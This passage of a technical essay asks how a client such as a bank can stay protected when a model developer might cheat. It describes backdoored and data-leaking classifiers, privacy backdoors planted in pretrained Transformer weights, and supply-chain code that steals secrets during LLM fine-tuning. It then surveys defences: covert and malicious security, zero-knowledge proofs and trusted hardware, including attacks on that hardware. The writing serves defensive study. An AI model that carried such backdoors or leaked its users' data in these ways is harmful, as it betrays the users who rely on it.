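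The newer method handles both, but only for simple patterns. A bank whose loans followed a nearly linear rule might fit its own formula, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues accept that cleaning a model is useful only if it takes less effort than training a new one. They call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models. Nobody knows a similar method for recognising faces or answering questions in English, where there is no obvious way to combine the answers for random inputs into the answer for a particular one.

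Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton and colleagues studied a related problem in 2024, in which the defender can read the weights but has no correctly labelled data. They found that defence is possible for some classes of function but not for others. In their version, the input the defender must classify is drawn at random. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose it, which is closer to the situation of a bank whose customers can buy altered applications.

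### Models trained to leak

A developer can also misuse a model without changing any decisions. In *Honest-but-Curious Nets*, Malekzadeh, Borovykh and Gündüz (2021) trained classifiers whose ordinary answers secretly reveal something else about the input. The user runs the classifier on private data and shows the server only the final scores.

In the simplest design, the server trains two classifiers, one for the agreed question and one for the secret question, and hides both in one model. Suppose the first detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling and the second detects the person's gender. Each gives 0 or 1, and the model outputs 0.8 times the first answer plus 0.2 times the second, which is always 0, 0.2, 0.8 or 1. A user who checks only whether the output is above 0.5 gets the right answer about the smile, and the server can work out both answers from the output.

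A user who inspects the model might notice that it contains two classifiers. Designs that are harder to detect use a standard network and change only the training. One hides the secret in the model's confidence. Scores of 0.95 and 0.75 both mean "smiling", but the server can take the more confident score to mean one gender and the less confident score to mean the other. The server trains the model to do this by adding a term to the loss that rewards confidence on pictures of one gender and penalises it on pictures of the other. In another design, the server trains a second, smaller network alongside the classifier to decode the secret from its scores. This design also works for secrets with more than two possible values, such as age groups.

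Malekzadeh and colleagues tested these designs on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs. The table shows how often the classifier was right about the smile and how often the server was right about the gender recorded for each picture.

| Classifier | What the server sees | Smile | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Raw scores | 92.15% | 68.20% |
| Leaking, with a decoder network | Raw scores | 92.36% | 97.21% |
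| Leaking, through confidence | Probabilities | 91.65% | 94.20% |

The standard classifier reveals almost nothing about gender. Guessing "woman" every time would do nearly as well, since about two thirds of the training pictures show women. With the decoder, the leaking classifier reveals gender almost as accurately as a classifier trained only to detect gender, which was right 97.67% of the time. The leaking classifier is also no worse than the standard one at detecting smiles, so the user can't discover the leak by testing accuracy.

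Attributes that are harder to detect leak less. The server was right about wavy hair 76.74% of the time from raw scores, compared with 57.93% for the standard classifier, but even a classifier trained to detect wavy hair was right only 77.29% of the time.

Encryption doesn't stop a developer from training a model whose score reveals a person's gender. The definition of security accepts any weights as the server's input and allows the server to learn whatever its output reveals. If that output is the score, private inference can run correctly, with a valid proof, and the server can still learn the person's gender. A protocol secure against malicious parties wouldn't prevent this either, because a trusted third party running the same weights would return the same score.

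Malekzadeh and colleagues call such a model an honest-but-curious classifier. The server itself is honest-but-curious if the protocol covers only inference, because it then follows every rule. If the protocol also prescribes ordinary training, the server doesn't qualify, because it broke the protocol when it trained the model.

The leak requires the server to receive the scores. A bank that doesn't share its decisions is safe from it, but many services need the result to work. Malekzadeh and colleagues mention an insurer that announced it was looking for signs of fraud in videos of its customers' faces. Such a company would need at least the fraud score, even if the customer's phone did all the computing. A client could send only a yes or no, which leaves almost no room for a hidden message, but then the server wouldn't receive the model's confidence.

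Users have few good ways to recognise a leaking classifier. Its outputs tend to be less confident than usual, but the server can train it to look more confident, which weakens the leak somewhat. Deleting the smallest weights weakened the leak in some tests, but when the server had trained the classifier to look confident, much of the leak remained with half the weights deleted. An auditor could look for a pattern in the scores, but would need pictures labelled with the leaked attribute and might not know which attribute that is.

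A client that trains its own replacement for the server's classifier can reproduce the original's leak. In one test, the client trained a network half as wide as the server's to imitate the classifier on the client's own unlabelled pictures. The server could infer gender from the original's outputs 92.73% of the time and from the copy's 91.62% of the time.

These experiments used 64-by-64-pixel images and a network with about 250,000 weights. Malekzadeh and colleagues don't prove that the leak is undetectable. But the method only requires changing the training loss, so a developer could use it on a much larger network, which would have more capacity to perform two tasks at once.

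### Pretrained models that capture the client's data

Instead of sending its records to the company, the bank could download a model that someone else has trained and adapt it to its own loans on its own machines, which is called fine-tuning. This keeps the records at the bank but doesn't guarantee their privacy, because whoever supplied the starting weights can set them up to capture the records.

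*Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) built such traps for several kinds of model, including Transformers. An attacker could then reconstruct individual fine-tuning records with guaranteed success. As in the attacks on federated learning, a neuron that only one record activates can reveal that record. Someone who knows the original weights can recover it by subtracting them from the final weights.

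Differential privacy helps less than many developers expect. They often accept a loose guarantee, such as ε = 8, because real attacks usually reveal much less than the worst case the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr show that attacks can come close to that worst case if the starting model has been tampered with. A loose guarantee is therefore unsafe unless the client trusts whoever supplied the starting model.

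A less ambitious attack prepares the model for membership inference. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a different paper with the same main title, the attacker changes a model's weights so that its error on chosen records is abnormal, then publishes the model. After a victim fine-tunes it and offers it as a service, the attacker can tell from its answers whether those records were in the victim's data. The attacker must already have the records but doesn't need to see the victim's weights. The paper adds that backdoors in pretrained models are typically hard to detect and may survive further fine-tuning.

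*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) reports that traps in the weights have trouble stealing random strings such as passwords and access keys. Its attack instead uses the program code that comes with a downloaded model. While the victim fine-tunes the model, the code looks for secrets and makes the model memorise them, so that the attacker can later extract them with a trigger. A careful bank is more likely to catch this attack, because a programmer can read the code before running it.

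## What can replace the assumption, and at what cost?

A client that doesn't trust the developer to follow the rules can use a protocol that makes cheating risky, demand proof that each step is correct, or rely on hardware that shields a program from the machine's owner. None of these options enforces every duty in the bank's contract, and most add much more overhead than an honest-but-curious protocol.

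### Making cheating risky

Aumann and Lindell proposed covert security with businesses in mind. A covert party is willing to cheat, but a high enough chance of being caught deters it because exposure would be embarrassing. The definition expresses this chance through a deterrence factor ε between 0 and 1. If a party attempts to cheat in a way that would succeed with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε·p.

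Their protocol adapts Yao's method, in which the company prepares a garbled circuit and the bank runs it. In the honest-but-curious version, the company sends one circuit and the bank has to trust that it computes the agreed function. In the covert version, the company sends ℓ circuits. The bank picks one at random to use and makes the company open all the others. The opened circuits don't expose the company's weights, which enter only the circuit that the bank uses. A company that tampers with one circuit escapes detection only if the bank picks that one, which happens with probability 1/ℓ.

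The company could also cheat when the bank enters the application. For each bit, the bank uses oblivious transfer to fetch a key for 0 or a key for 1. Suppose the company supplies a useless key for 1. If the bank's bit is 1, the circuit fails and the bank complains, which tells the company what the bit was. To prevent this, the bank splits each bit into m random bits whose XOR is the real one. Any m − 1 of these reveal nothing, so the company would have to spoil a key for all m, and the bank would then fail to notice with probability at most 2^(1−m). The protocol's deterrence factor combines both risks:

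ε = (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m))

With ℓ = m = 3, this is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. With ℓ = m = 10, it is 9/10 × 511/512, or about 0.9.

The traffic for the circuits grows in proportion to ℓ, and the bank needs m oblivious transfers for each input bit. A deterrence factor of 1/2 therefore costs roughly three times as much as the honest-but-curious version, and 0.9 costs roughly ten times as much. In a comparable protocol of the time that withstood malicious parties, the traffic grew with a number that had to be at least 680, although researchers conjectured that 160 would do. (They have since found much cheaper methods.)

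Covert security still lets the company cheat successfully. With ε = 1/2, an attempt can work half the time, and the company may then read the bank's data or change the result. If the company gains G when it gets away with cheating and loses L when it is caught, it comes out ahead on average when (1 − ε)G is greater than εL. That requires G to be greater than L when ε = 1/2, and greater than 9L when ε = 0.9. At ε = 1/2, the chance of getting away with cheating ten times in a row is less than one in 1,000.

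A company caught cheating may still keep the data it obtained. Aumann and Lindell give several versions of their definition, and in one of them the cheating party learns the honest party's inputs whether or not it is caught. Under the strictest version, a party that is caught learns nothing. That version is clearly better for loan records, because the bank can't make the company forget them.

Cheval, Delaune and Ryan, in *Tests for establishing security properties*, describe cloud providers similarly, as "malicious but cautious". Such a provider does whatever it can get away with but never leaves verifiable evidence. Users have a set of tests, and the provider avoids any action that would make one fail. This model has no deterrence factor.

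One of their examples is Certificate Transparency, which monitors the authorities that vouch for websites' encryption keys. An authority has to record every certificate in a public log. It summarises the log with a chain of fingerprints, each computed from the latest certificate and the previous fingerprint, so altering an old entry would change all the later fingerprints. A browser stores the last fingerprint it saw and checks that the current log extends it. A dishonest authority can still issue a false certificate, but the website's real owner can find it in the log.

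The malicious-but-cautious model seems realistic for the loan company, but it protects the bank only against cheating that the bank's tests can detect. Such a company would have no reason to refrain from planting an undetectable backdoor.

### Forcing every message to be correct

Malicious security removes the need to deter anyone. The general method that Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson published in 1987 turns any honest-but-curious protocol into one that withstands malicious parties. Cryptographers call it a compiler, because it takes one protocol and produces another. The new protocol works as follows:

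1. Each party commits to its input, which fixes the input without revealing it.
2. The parties toss each other's coins jointly. For the company's coins, the company commits to a random string r, the bank replies with a random string s, and the company must use r ⊕ s. The company can't steer the result because it committed to r before seeing s, and the bank doesn't learn the coins because it never sees r.
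3. With every message, the sender includes a zero-knowledge proof that the agreed program would produce exactly this message from the committed input, the coins and the messages so far.

A receiver in oblivious transfer can't get both bits if it has to take y₀ from coins it didn't choose and prove that it did so, because it then can't know the matching x₀.

The compiler can't prevent a company from committing to a poor model and using it faithfully. A party can also stop at any time and leave the other without a result.

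The theorem shows that protection is possible for any function, but Aumann and Lindell note that such general results typically don't yield protocols efficient enough for practical use. A neural network needs millions or billions of multiplications, so designers look for a more efficient check that suits arithmetic on shared numbers.

### Tags on shared numbers

In the earlier multiplication example, server 1 changed the product from 15 to 21 by adding 6 to its piece, and server 2 could not detect the change. An authentication tag would expose it.

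Tags work best when the arithmetic wraps round at a prime number, so suppose it wraps at 37 instead of 32. Server 1's piece of the product is 27 and server 2's is 25, which add up to 52, or 15. Server 2 also holds two secret random numbers, Δ = 10 and K = 8. Server 1 holds a tag M for its piece, x, computed with the formula that Chen and colleagues use in *Conan*:

M = K + Δ·x

Here M is 8 + 270 = 278, which wraps round to 19. The servers create the tags with a protocol that gives server 1 the tag without revealing Δ or K to it, and without revealing the piece to server 2.

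Now server 1 adds 6 and reports 33 instead of 27, which would make the product 21. Server 2 computes 8 + 10 × 33 = 338, which wraps round to 5. The tag is 19, so server 2 knows that something is wrong and stops. To get away with the change, server 1 would have had to add 6Δ to its tag. It doesn't know Δ, and all 37 values of 6Δ are equally likely, so a guess works one time in 37. With a prime above 2⁴⁰, it works less than one time in a trillion. (If the arithmetic wrapped at 32, an error of 16 would change the tag by either 0 or 16, and server 1 could guess right half the time.)

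The servers can compute the tag for each result from the tags and K's they already have. When server 1 adds two pieces, it also adds their tags, and server 2 adds the matching K's. Multiplying by a public number works the same way. Once the servers have opened the masked values x − a and w − b, the rest of the Beaver formula uses only these steps, so the product gets a valid tag if the pieces of the triple have valid tags. The opened values also have tags, which prevents server 1 from lying about them. But the servers must check separately that c equals ab, since a tag shows only that nobody has changed a number since it was tagged.

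If either server might cheat, both need tags on their pieces. A server that fails a check can still stop the bank from getting its answer, but it can't pass off a wrong answer as correct.

Protection against malicious parties needs extra communication. In SPDZ, a widely used family of protocols that stays secure as long as at least one party is honest, n honest-but-curious parties send about 4n numbers for each multiplication. Earlier versions that protected against malicious parties needed at least 10n or an additional encryption scheme. *Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ* (Li and Song, 2026) reduces this to 4n. Its protocol leaves most intermediate values without authentication tags and checks the whole calculation afterwards, which adds little traffic. It assumes that the parties can expand short seeds into large supplies of suitably related random numbers. "Free" refers only to the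 traffic for each multiplication, so the parties may still have to do more computing.

### The price for Transformers

Published timings are a poor guide to how much malicious security slows a system, because most papers use different models, networks and assumptions. Das and colleagues audited private inference systems and found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had directly comparable published results. The best evidence comes from researchers who build the same system with and without malicious security, as Cheng, Xia and colleagues did in *Mosformer* (2025).

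*Mosformer* uses three servers, at most one of which may cheat. The servers duplicate some of the work so they can compare results. They do much of the work before the client's input arrives. The table shows the costs on a fast local network for two small language models, each with a little over 100 million weights.

| Model and input | Cost | Honest-but-curious | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 128 tokens | Time after the input arrives | 20 s | 59 s |
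| BERT, 128 tokens | Preparation time | 323 s | 548 s |
| BERT, 128 tokens | Total traffic | 42 GB | 72 GB |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | Time after the input arrives | 10 s | 39 s |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | Preparation time | 160 s | 274 s |
| GPT-2, 64 tokens | Total traffic | 21 GB | 37 GB |

The client waits three to four times as long for an answer, and the total time is about 1.8 times as long. Cheng and colleagues emphasise that their maliciously secure version answers faster than several two-party honest-but-curious systems. One of these, BumbleBee, took 185 seconds for BERT, but that was its total time, because it needs no preparation. *Mosformer*'s total was 607 seconds.

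*SMASH* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the communication needed for malicious security when there are many servers. For functions such as ReLU, its traffic grows in proportion to the number of servers, rather than with the square of that number as in earlier malicious-secure systems. It ran up to 18.9 times faster than those systems and used up to 103 times less communication. Because these figures compare it only with other malicious-secure systems, they don't show how much more time and communication it needs than an honest-but-curious system.

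The methods in both papers are still far from handling current models. Das and colleagues project that, even with honest-but-curious parties, the interactive methods they studied would need 18 to 58 GB of traffic per token for a 70-billion-weight model. If malicious security multiplied this by four, as it did for *Mosformer*'s BERT traffic after the input arrived, each token would need roughly 70 to 230 GB.

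### Guarding against one side only

A protocol has less overhead if it only has to withstand cheating by one party. After preparation, *Muse*, which checks only the client, takes 1.7 to 2.2 times as long as an equivalent honest-but-curious protocol and uses 1.4 times as much communication. Its total overhead is much higher because most of the extra work happens during preparation.

Much of that work consists of computing tags for the results of each ReLU. *SIMC* (Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) delivers these tags using the random-looking keys that a garbled circuit already produces for each output bit. It needs 23 to 29 times less communication than *Muse* and runs up to 11.4 times faster. *CRISP* (Fang and colleagues) cuts *SIMC*'s communication by up to another 94%. CKKS encrypts complex numbers, which have two parts, so *CRISP* can handle both a value and its check with a single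 encrypted multiplication.

These three systems protect the company's weights from its customers. They do nothing for a bank that worries about the company.

*Fusion* protects the bank with test questions. In one of its settings, the bank sends five copies of each real query, adds public samples whose answers it knows, and shuffles everything. The server can't read the inputs, so it can't tell which are copies of the same query. To change one applicant's decision unnoticed, it has to change its answers to all five copies in the same way and leave its other answers unchanged. With 512 applicants, the bank sends 2,560 inputs, even without the public samples, and a server that picks five at random has about a one in 1.8 trillion chance of picking five copies of the same query. The public samples expose a server that uses a poor model for every input.

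This requires the client to run every query five times. For ResNet50, a standard image classifier, *Fusion* took 8.7 minutes and 10.1 GiB of communication over a long-distance network. It was 1.18 times faster than CrypTFlow2, an older honest-but-curious system, presumably because *Fusion* converted a faster protocol.

*Conan* is also meant to stop a server that steals the client's data and still answers correctly, which *Fusion*'s test samples can't detect. The server commits to its weights by accepting tags on them, then proves in zero knowledge that the committed model is accurate enough on test data the client chose. Every later query must use the same weights. The client holds Δ and checks the server's work. The client also prepares the garbled circuits, because only the party that prepares a circuit can rig it.

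Tags also let the server prove that it multiplied correctly. Suppose it knows x and w and reports their product as z. It holds the tags Mₓ = Kₓ + Δx and M_w = K_w + Δw, and the client holds Kₓ, K_w and Δ. If z = xw, then

KₓK_w − zΔ² = MₓM_w − (Mₓw + M_w x)Δ

The client can compute the left side. The server knows everything on the right except Δ, so it sends masked versions of MₓM_w and Mₓw + M_w x, and the client uses Δ to compute the right side and compares the two. If z is wrong, the two sides differ by (xw − z)Δ², which the server can't cancel without knowing Δ. The parties can combine many of these checks into one. Chen and colleagues report up to 163 times less communication and 67 times less computation than general malicious-secure protocols.

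Sperling and Kulkarni's *SONNI* is designed to stop the Silver Platter attack, in which a cloud server hands the company's encrypted weights to the bank. Each encrypted message holds a long list of numbers, so the company can hide random test values among the applicant's details and have the server apply a secret test function to them. Before helping to decrypt the decision, the company asks the bank for a fingerprint of the test results. If the server has returned weights instead, the fingerprint will be wrong and the company will refuse to help. For a model with 32,000 weights, the test values take up 0.2% of the space in each message.

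### Proving that the promised model gave the answer

A company can also prove afterwards that it ran the right model. It publishes a commitment to its weights, and with each answer it sends a zero-knowledge proof that those weights and the bank's input produce that answer.

Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose X is a table with 4,096 numbers for each of 512 tokens, and a layer multiplies it by a table W of 4,096 × 4,096 weights to get Y. This takes 8.6 billion multiplications. A checker can draw a random list of numbers r and compare X(Wr) with Yr, which takes about 21 million multiplications. If Y is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ. The bank doesn't have W, so in a real proof the company does most of the checking work too. A technique called sum-check reduces the claim that Y is correct to a claim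 about the committed weights at a random point, which the company proves using its commitment.

These proofs have become much faster. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the 2024 system zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B, and the client took 2.4 seconds to check the proof. *Sable* (November 2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per weight and token for Qwen2.5-32B. At that rate, a proof for 1,000 tokens takes 15 to 24 seconds. zkLLM needed 30.2 picoseconds per weight and token on a 13-billion-weight model.

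Part of the improvement comes from a faster graphics processor, and *Sable* doesn't yet hide the weights. Another system, FlashProve, hides them and took 0.56 picoseconds per active weight per token on a much larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) adapts the idea to commercial services. The provider commits to the weights when it publishes the model, and they stay hidden however many proofs it issues.

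On ordinary processors, proofs are slow even for small models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, with only 16 tokens of text. For models that lack a specialised system, *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) offers a general tool that generates proofs up to six times faster than an earlier one.

*Towards Verifiable AI* also describes a much faster check. The server commits to all its intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network. The client can check these in about 12 milliseconds. But checking one path may miss a change elsewhere in the network, and it shows the client some of the weights.

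A full proof would catch a provider that quietly answers with a cheaper or more heavily quantised model, as long as it had committed to the real one. It doesn't protect the client's privacy, since the provider normally has to read the input to compute the answer and the proof. It can also be made for any weights, so a provider can produce valid proofs for a model with a backdoor.

### Proving how the company trained the model

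A proof of training would show that the company produced the weights by running the agreed program on the agreed data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains why this is much harder than proving inference. Training takes far longer, each step depends on the one before, and many steps involve randomness.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Kaizen system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, a run of 10,000 steps would take more than 100 days to prove. Proving that a company trained a model with differential privacy can take around 100 hours, even on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

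Liang and colleagues therefore have the company prove instead that it computed the finished model's score on a test correctly. The auditor chooses the measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word. The company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't tailor the model to them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times don't depend on how long the training lasted.

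This is a stronger version of the bank's test on held-back records, because it works even if the company never shows anyone the model. But the proof doesn't cover how the company trained the model. It also applies only to a copy of the model whose weights are rounded to whole numbers, so the bank needs some assurance that the company uses that copy.

### Who tosses the coins?

Even a complete proof of training does not always rule out a backdoor. If the company may supply its own random coins, the proof shows only that some set of coins produces this model from the data. A company that tampered only with the coins, as in the random Fourier feature backdoor, could therefore give the bank a valid proof of every step.

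The bank can prevent this by tossing the coins jointly with the company, as in the 1987 compiler, once the company has committed to its data. The training program expands the result into all the random values it needs, and the proof must cover this expansion as well as the training. The company can't prepare weights that match a secret key, because it doesn't know the starting weights until the bank has replied.

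The joint coins have to determine everything the program leaves to chance, including the order of the training examples. In 2021, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor just by choosing the order in which a model sees ordinary training examples. The bank should also refuse requests to restart, because a company that can abandon a run after seeing the coins, perhaps by blaming a crash, can keep drawing until it gets coins it likes.

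None of this helps if the company chose the training method. A bank without expertise may accept a program that includes a signature check disguised as an ordinary part of the network. The company can then toss coins jointly with the bank, train as agreed and prove it, and the classifier will still have the backdoor because the agreed program put it there. A backdoor can also come from starting weights that someone else trained, or from records the company adds to the bank's. To benefit from the proof, the bank needs a method that it or someone it trusts has examined, such as a published standard one.

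### Trusted hardware

A processor with a sealed-off area can offer similar assurances with far less computation. The bank finds out what is running there through a procedure called remote attestation:

1. The bank sends the machine a fresh random number, so that the company can't reuse an old reply.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program in the sealed-off area. It signs the fingerprint together with the bank's number and an encryption key that the program has just created.
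3. The bank checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, and that the fingerprint matches the agreed program.
4. The bank encrypts its records with the program's key and sends them.

The program can also generate its random numbers inside the sealed-off area, where the company can't choose them. In a 2024 benchmark on an Nvidia H100, Jianwei Zhu, Hang Yin and colleagues found that this kind of isolation slowed most typical requests to language models by less than 7%.

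All of this depends on keeping the signing key secret, and researchers published several ways to undermine it in autumn 2025. The attackers insert a small circuit board between the processor and its memory chips. The processor encrypts the data it stores in memory, but recent server chips generally produce the same ciphertext whenever they write the same value to the same address. An attacker who records the traffic can therefore recognise repeated values.

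WireTap recorded memory traffic to extract the key with which an Intel SGX machine signs its attestations. Battering RAM, which needs about $50 of parts, instead redirects the processor to the wrong memory addresses, and broke protections from both Intel and AMD. TEE.fail extended the recording method to newer DDR5 memory with equipment that cost less than $1,000. It also showed how to use stolen keys to undermine attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors.

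With a stolen key, the company could sign a statement that the agreed program is running in a sealed-off area, while running a different program on readable loan records. The bank would see a valid signature. Intel and AMD don't promise that their products will prevent physical attacks like these. The attacks require access to the machine, which rules out most criminals but not a company that owns its servers. The bank is safer if the hardware belongs to an independent operator with no reason to help the company.

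Designers can combine methods to limit the damage if one fails. CrypTFlow (2020) uses trusted hardware to make servers follow the protocol, but relies on secret sharing to keep the data secret. If the hardware fails, a server can cheat, but one that follows the protocol and only inspects what it receives still learns nothing about the data.

### What each option enforces

The table compares the options by the company's duties towards the bank. It leaves out *Muse*, *SIMC* and *CRISP*, which bind only the client, and *SONNI*, which protects the company from the bank and a cloud server.

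| Option | Duties it enforces | What the bank still assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert security | Run the agreed program and return the true result, with a known chance of catching a breach | Getting caught would hurt the company, and the model is the promised one | About 3 times the honest-but-curious cost for ε = 1/2, and 10 times for ε = 0.9 |
| The 1987 compiler | Run the agreed program, use the prescribed coins and return the true result | The company committed to the promised model | Too slow for neural networks |
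| Tags or redundant work on shared numbers | Run the agreed program and return the true result, or none | The model is the promised one, and no more servers cheat or collude than the protocol allows | About 1.8 times the total time in *Mosformer*, and 3 to 4 times the wait |
| *Fusion* | Return true results from a sufficiently accurate model | The server doesn't steal data while answering correctly, and the model has no backdoor | Five runs of each query, plus test samples |
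| *Conan* | Run the agreed program on one committed, sufficiently accurate model and return the true result | The model has no backdoor | Up to 163 times less traffic than general malicious-secure protocols |
| Proof of inference | Use the committed model and return the true result | The company doesn't misuse the inputs it reads, and the model has no backdoor | About 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens for 32 billion weights, without hiding them |
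| Proof of a finished model's score | Reach the agreed score with the committed model | The company trained the model honestly and uses the same one afterwards | 131 seconds for the main operations with 13 billion weights |
| Proof of training | Run the agreed program on the agreed data, with the prescribed coins if the parties toss them jointly | The agreed program leaves no room for a backdoor, and the company doesn't misuse the records it reads | About 15 minutes per step for a small image classifier |
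| Trusted hardware | Run the agreed program, use the prescribed coins, return the true result and keep out of the program's memory | The chip's design is sound, nobody tampers with the machine, and the agreed program is safe | Often less than 7% more time |
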